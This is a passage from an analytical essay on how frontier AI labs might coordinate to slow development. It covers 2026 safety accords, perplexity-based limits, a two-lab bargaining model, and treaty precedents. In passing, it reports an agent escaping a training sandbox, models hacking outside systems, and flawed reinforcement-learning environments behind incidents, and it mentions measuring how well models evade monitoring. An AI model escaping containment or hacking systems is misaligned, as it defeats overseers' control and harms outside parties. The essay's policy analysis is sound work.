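| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 29 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Four layers of controls and audits, and regular meetings on safety standards | Penalties and any limit on speed |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 9 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines and common limits on risk |
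| *People must remain in control of the future*, November 30 | Nobody except OpenAI | Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | The first limit, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that crossed it |

The White House accord gives the most detail about what happens inside a company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

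Amodei and Trump's adviser David Sacks disagreed on how much it had settled. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The Paris Call is even looser. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France and Canada signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

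OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is a proposal, so it binds nobody yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises its two principles. The limits on AI could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

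None of the three documents has one developer give up part of its lead in return for another doing the same. A company could sign the first two whether it was ahead or behind, so the signatures are weak evidence of whether leaders will accept a real limit.

### Did the danger bring the developers together?

News about danger is the obvious explanation for the calls to slow down. Amodei cited the incident and had opposed a pause when models were weaker. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. A pause that hurts a company's competitive position is better evidence of changed beliefs than a signature on a voluntary accord, although OpenAI presumably had to stop those models anyway to find out what had gone wrong.

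A New York Times report that Basu mentions suggests that the vividness of the evidence mattered too. It says OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the incident persuaded people in a way the warnings had not. This supports the view that people agree only once they have seen something go wrong, but it is an uncomfortable argument for waiting because the next incident might be a disaster.

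Other events in the same few weeks could also explain the change. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points to employee resignations and to warnings from former researchers that had spread widely online. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan so it could serve existing ones. A company that can barely run its current model loses less by delaying the next one. In the two-lab model, c would have fallen at about the same time as b rose, and both changes make a deal easier.

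According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost, but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. His reason had as much to do with reputation as with danger. Investors may care about that confidence, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI postponed its sale while it worked on safety.

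A suspicious rival could also think Anthropic called for a slowdown because it believed it was behind. The call came a few weeks after OpenAI announced a large advance in August, and a company that thinks it is behind benefits if everyone slows down. But OpenAI had paused before Amodei wrote his essay and then agreed with him, which a lab confident in its lead would not do in the two-lab model. Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

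My own guess would be worth little here, and nobody has a second 2026 without the incident to compare with the first. — 

The sequence fits the idea that news about danger makes developers more willing to talk, but none of them has yet accepted a binding limit on speed. In the two-lab model, even a leader would accept one if it valued the extra safety more than the sales it would lose. Either the leaders don't value the extra safety that highly, or the obstacles ABC News lists, such as competition with China and Trump's opposition, are stopping them.

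### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests setting its proposed limits in terms of perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. Developers lower the loss during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text.

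*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's scores on November 22 and proposed that developers use the measure for shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains how this could work. Each lab would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This is an if-then commitment. It resembles the parallel promises from Seoul more than a trade, because each lab would adopt it individually.

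OpenAI's scores also show how quickly a number agreed in advance can go out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If developers had agreed in 2025 to stop when the loss had fallen by another 0.1, they would have expected to reach that limit in about four and a half years at the old pace, but at the new pace it takes less than eight months.

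The change may be less dramatic than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

Kaplan accepts that the loss is an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it as a limit for three reasons, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports in detail.

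The loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

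Developers could also cheat easily by training a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. If the limit applied only to pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

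He suggests that developers also track how capable a model is once its training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure, and Anthropic has rewritten its definition of the AI research speedup twice this year.

Pachocki wrote that publishing the scores gives rivals a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. Both companies therefore revealed where they stood to get a common measure, while the limits were still under discussion.

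The damage is probably small, because the scores are hard to compare. Mowshowitz points out that companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, both of which affect the result. The curves are therefore a better guide to how fast each company is improving than to which is ahead. He thinks the trend within each company's models matters most at first. Two companies could agree to limit their own rates of improvement without settling which of them leads.

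A common limit, by contrast, would require someone to test both companies' models on the same text. Everyone could then see which company would reach the limit first, unless the tester reported only whether a model had passed it.

The choice of measure can also favour one company over another. By Kaplan's figures, a limit on loss would restrict a developer with a model like GPT-4.5, while a limit on overall ability would restrict one with a model like o3. A developer that knows its next model's scores can argue for whichever measure would restrict its rival. Kaplan's objections don't depend on who is ahead, but developers would have less reason to suspect one another if they chose the measure before training the models it would cover.

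### Agreeing on the procedure first

Developers could agree early on who does the measuring, how that evaluator decides when a delay is justified, and how they will share the cost, because these questions become harder to settle once they know who is ahead. The evaluator would set the numbers later, when there is more evidence.

In the two-lab model, suppose that a delay still costs the leader 10, but nobody knows yet whether b is 3 or 9. The two values are equally likely, and the labs are equally likely to cross first. They can't pay each other.

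| What the labs do | Each lab's expected gain if b is 3 | Each lab's expected gain if b is 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise now that the leader will always delay | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Wait until they know both b and the leader | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise now that the leader will delay if an evaluator finds that b is above 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Waiting fails even if b turns out to be 9, because the leader would lose 1 by signing and therefore refuses. The promise to follow an evaluator's finding works best because it avoids pointless delays but still holds the leader to useful ones.

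A promise that ties the delay to the evaluator's finding is also easier to enforce. The leader never loses more than 1 by keeping it, whereas under the fixed promise, a leader that learns b is only 3 would lose 7. A much smaller deposit would therefore be enough to make the leader comply.

All of this depends on the evaluator. Estimating the benefit of a delay is harder than testing what a model can do, and the leading lab will want a low estimate while its rival wants a high one. The labs should therefore appoint and fund the evaluator before either knows which estimate it will prefer. OpenAI's November proposal leaves the numbers open, which is sensible on this argument, but it also doesn't specify who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Developers would do best to settle those two points now.

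The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, worked somewhat like this. Countries first agreed to halve their production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century, and to review the rules regularly in light of new science. If they couldn't reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and the change would bind every member. As the evidence became stronger, countries agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date for industrial countries to 1996.

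New chemicals needed a separate amendment, which each country could decline to ratify. An AI agreement could likewise allow quick changes to the thresholds for listed abilities but require fresh consent for unforeseen ones. But chemical companies developed substitutes, and AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model. With only two labs, a two-thirds vote would also require both to agree, so an outsider would have to decide.

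### Review dates and expiry dates

A party that fears binding itself too early may still sign if it knows it can reopen the terms later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries that signed it didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible. No country asked for the review when the time came, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead. But nobody had found a deposit worth fighting over, so the treaty never had to restrain a country that knew it would gain from mining.

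In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued that countries limit the length of an agreement to protect themselves against an unexpectedly bad share of the gains. She argued that renegotiation is worth the effort when they expect to learn something important before the agreement expires. Her main case was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. In 1995, its members extended it indefinitely.

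Early signing insures the weaker side, but with a review clause that insurance lasts only until the review. The clause can also start the race for bargaining power that Forethought fears, and that race might break up the original deal before it expires.

Suppose the stronger lab will get terms worth 20 more than the weaker lab's, and each lab can spend 1 on faster development to raise its chance of being the stronger by ten percentage points. Spending 1 gains a lab 2 on average, so both labs do it, their efforts cancel out, and each ends up 1 worse off. If the difference in terms is only 8, spending 1 gains a lab only 0.8 on average, so neither does it.

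The labs can therefore discourage a race by limiting how much a review can change. They might allow it to adjust the thresholds but not how they share the costs. Keeping the old terms in force until everyone agrees on new ones also helps, because a leading lab then has to persuade the others to change anything, whereas it could let an expiring deal run out.

Forethought also suggests that, in case a deal turns out to be unwise, the parties could agree to let a future AI model, chosen in advance, void it if the model judges that they reasoned badly when they signed. Courts already release people from contracts in extreme cases, such as duress or certain kinds of mistake, but not for poor judgement alone. Rival developers would probably hesitate to give this power to a model that one of them had built.

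The other suggestion is to cap what anyone can sign away, for instance at 10% of their claim on future resources. A first agreement between labs could similarly limit each delay to three months. Amodei's ideas for international agreements also start small. ABC News reports that he thinks the most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still.

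Thirty years was a reasonable time to wait before reviewing the agreement on Antarctica, where little was changing. AI developers would need a review every few months, so they would always be preparing for the next one. They could instead hold a review whenever a model crosses a threshold, but by then everyone would know which lab was ahead. It may be better to write the adjustments into the original agreement, for example by loosening each limit by a set amount once the evaluator confirms that a particular safeguard works. The labs would then only need to renegotiate what counts as a working safeguard, and they could let the evaluator decide that.
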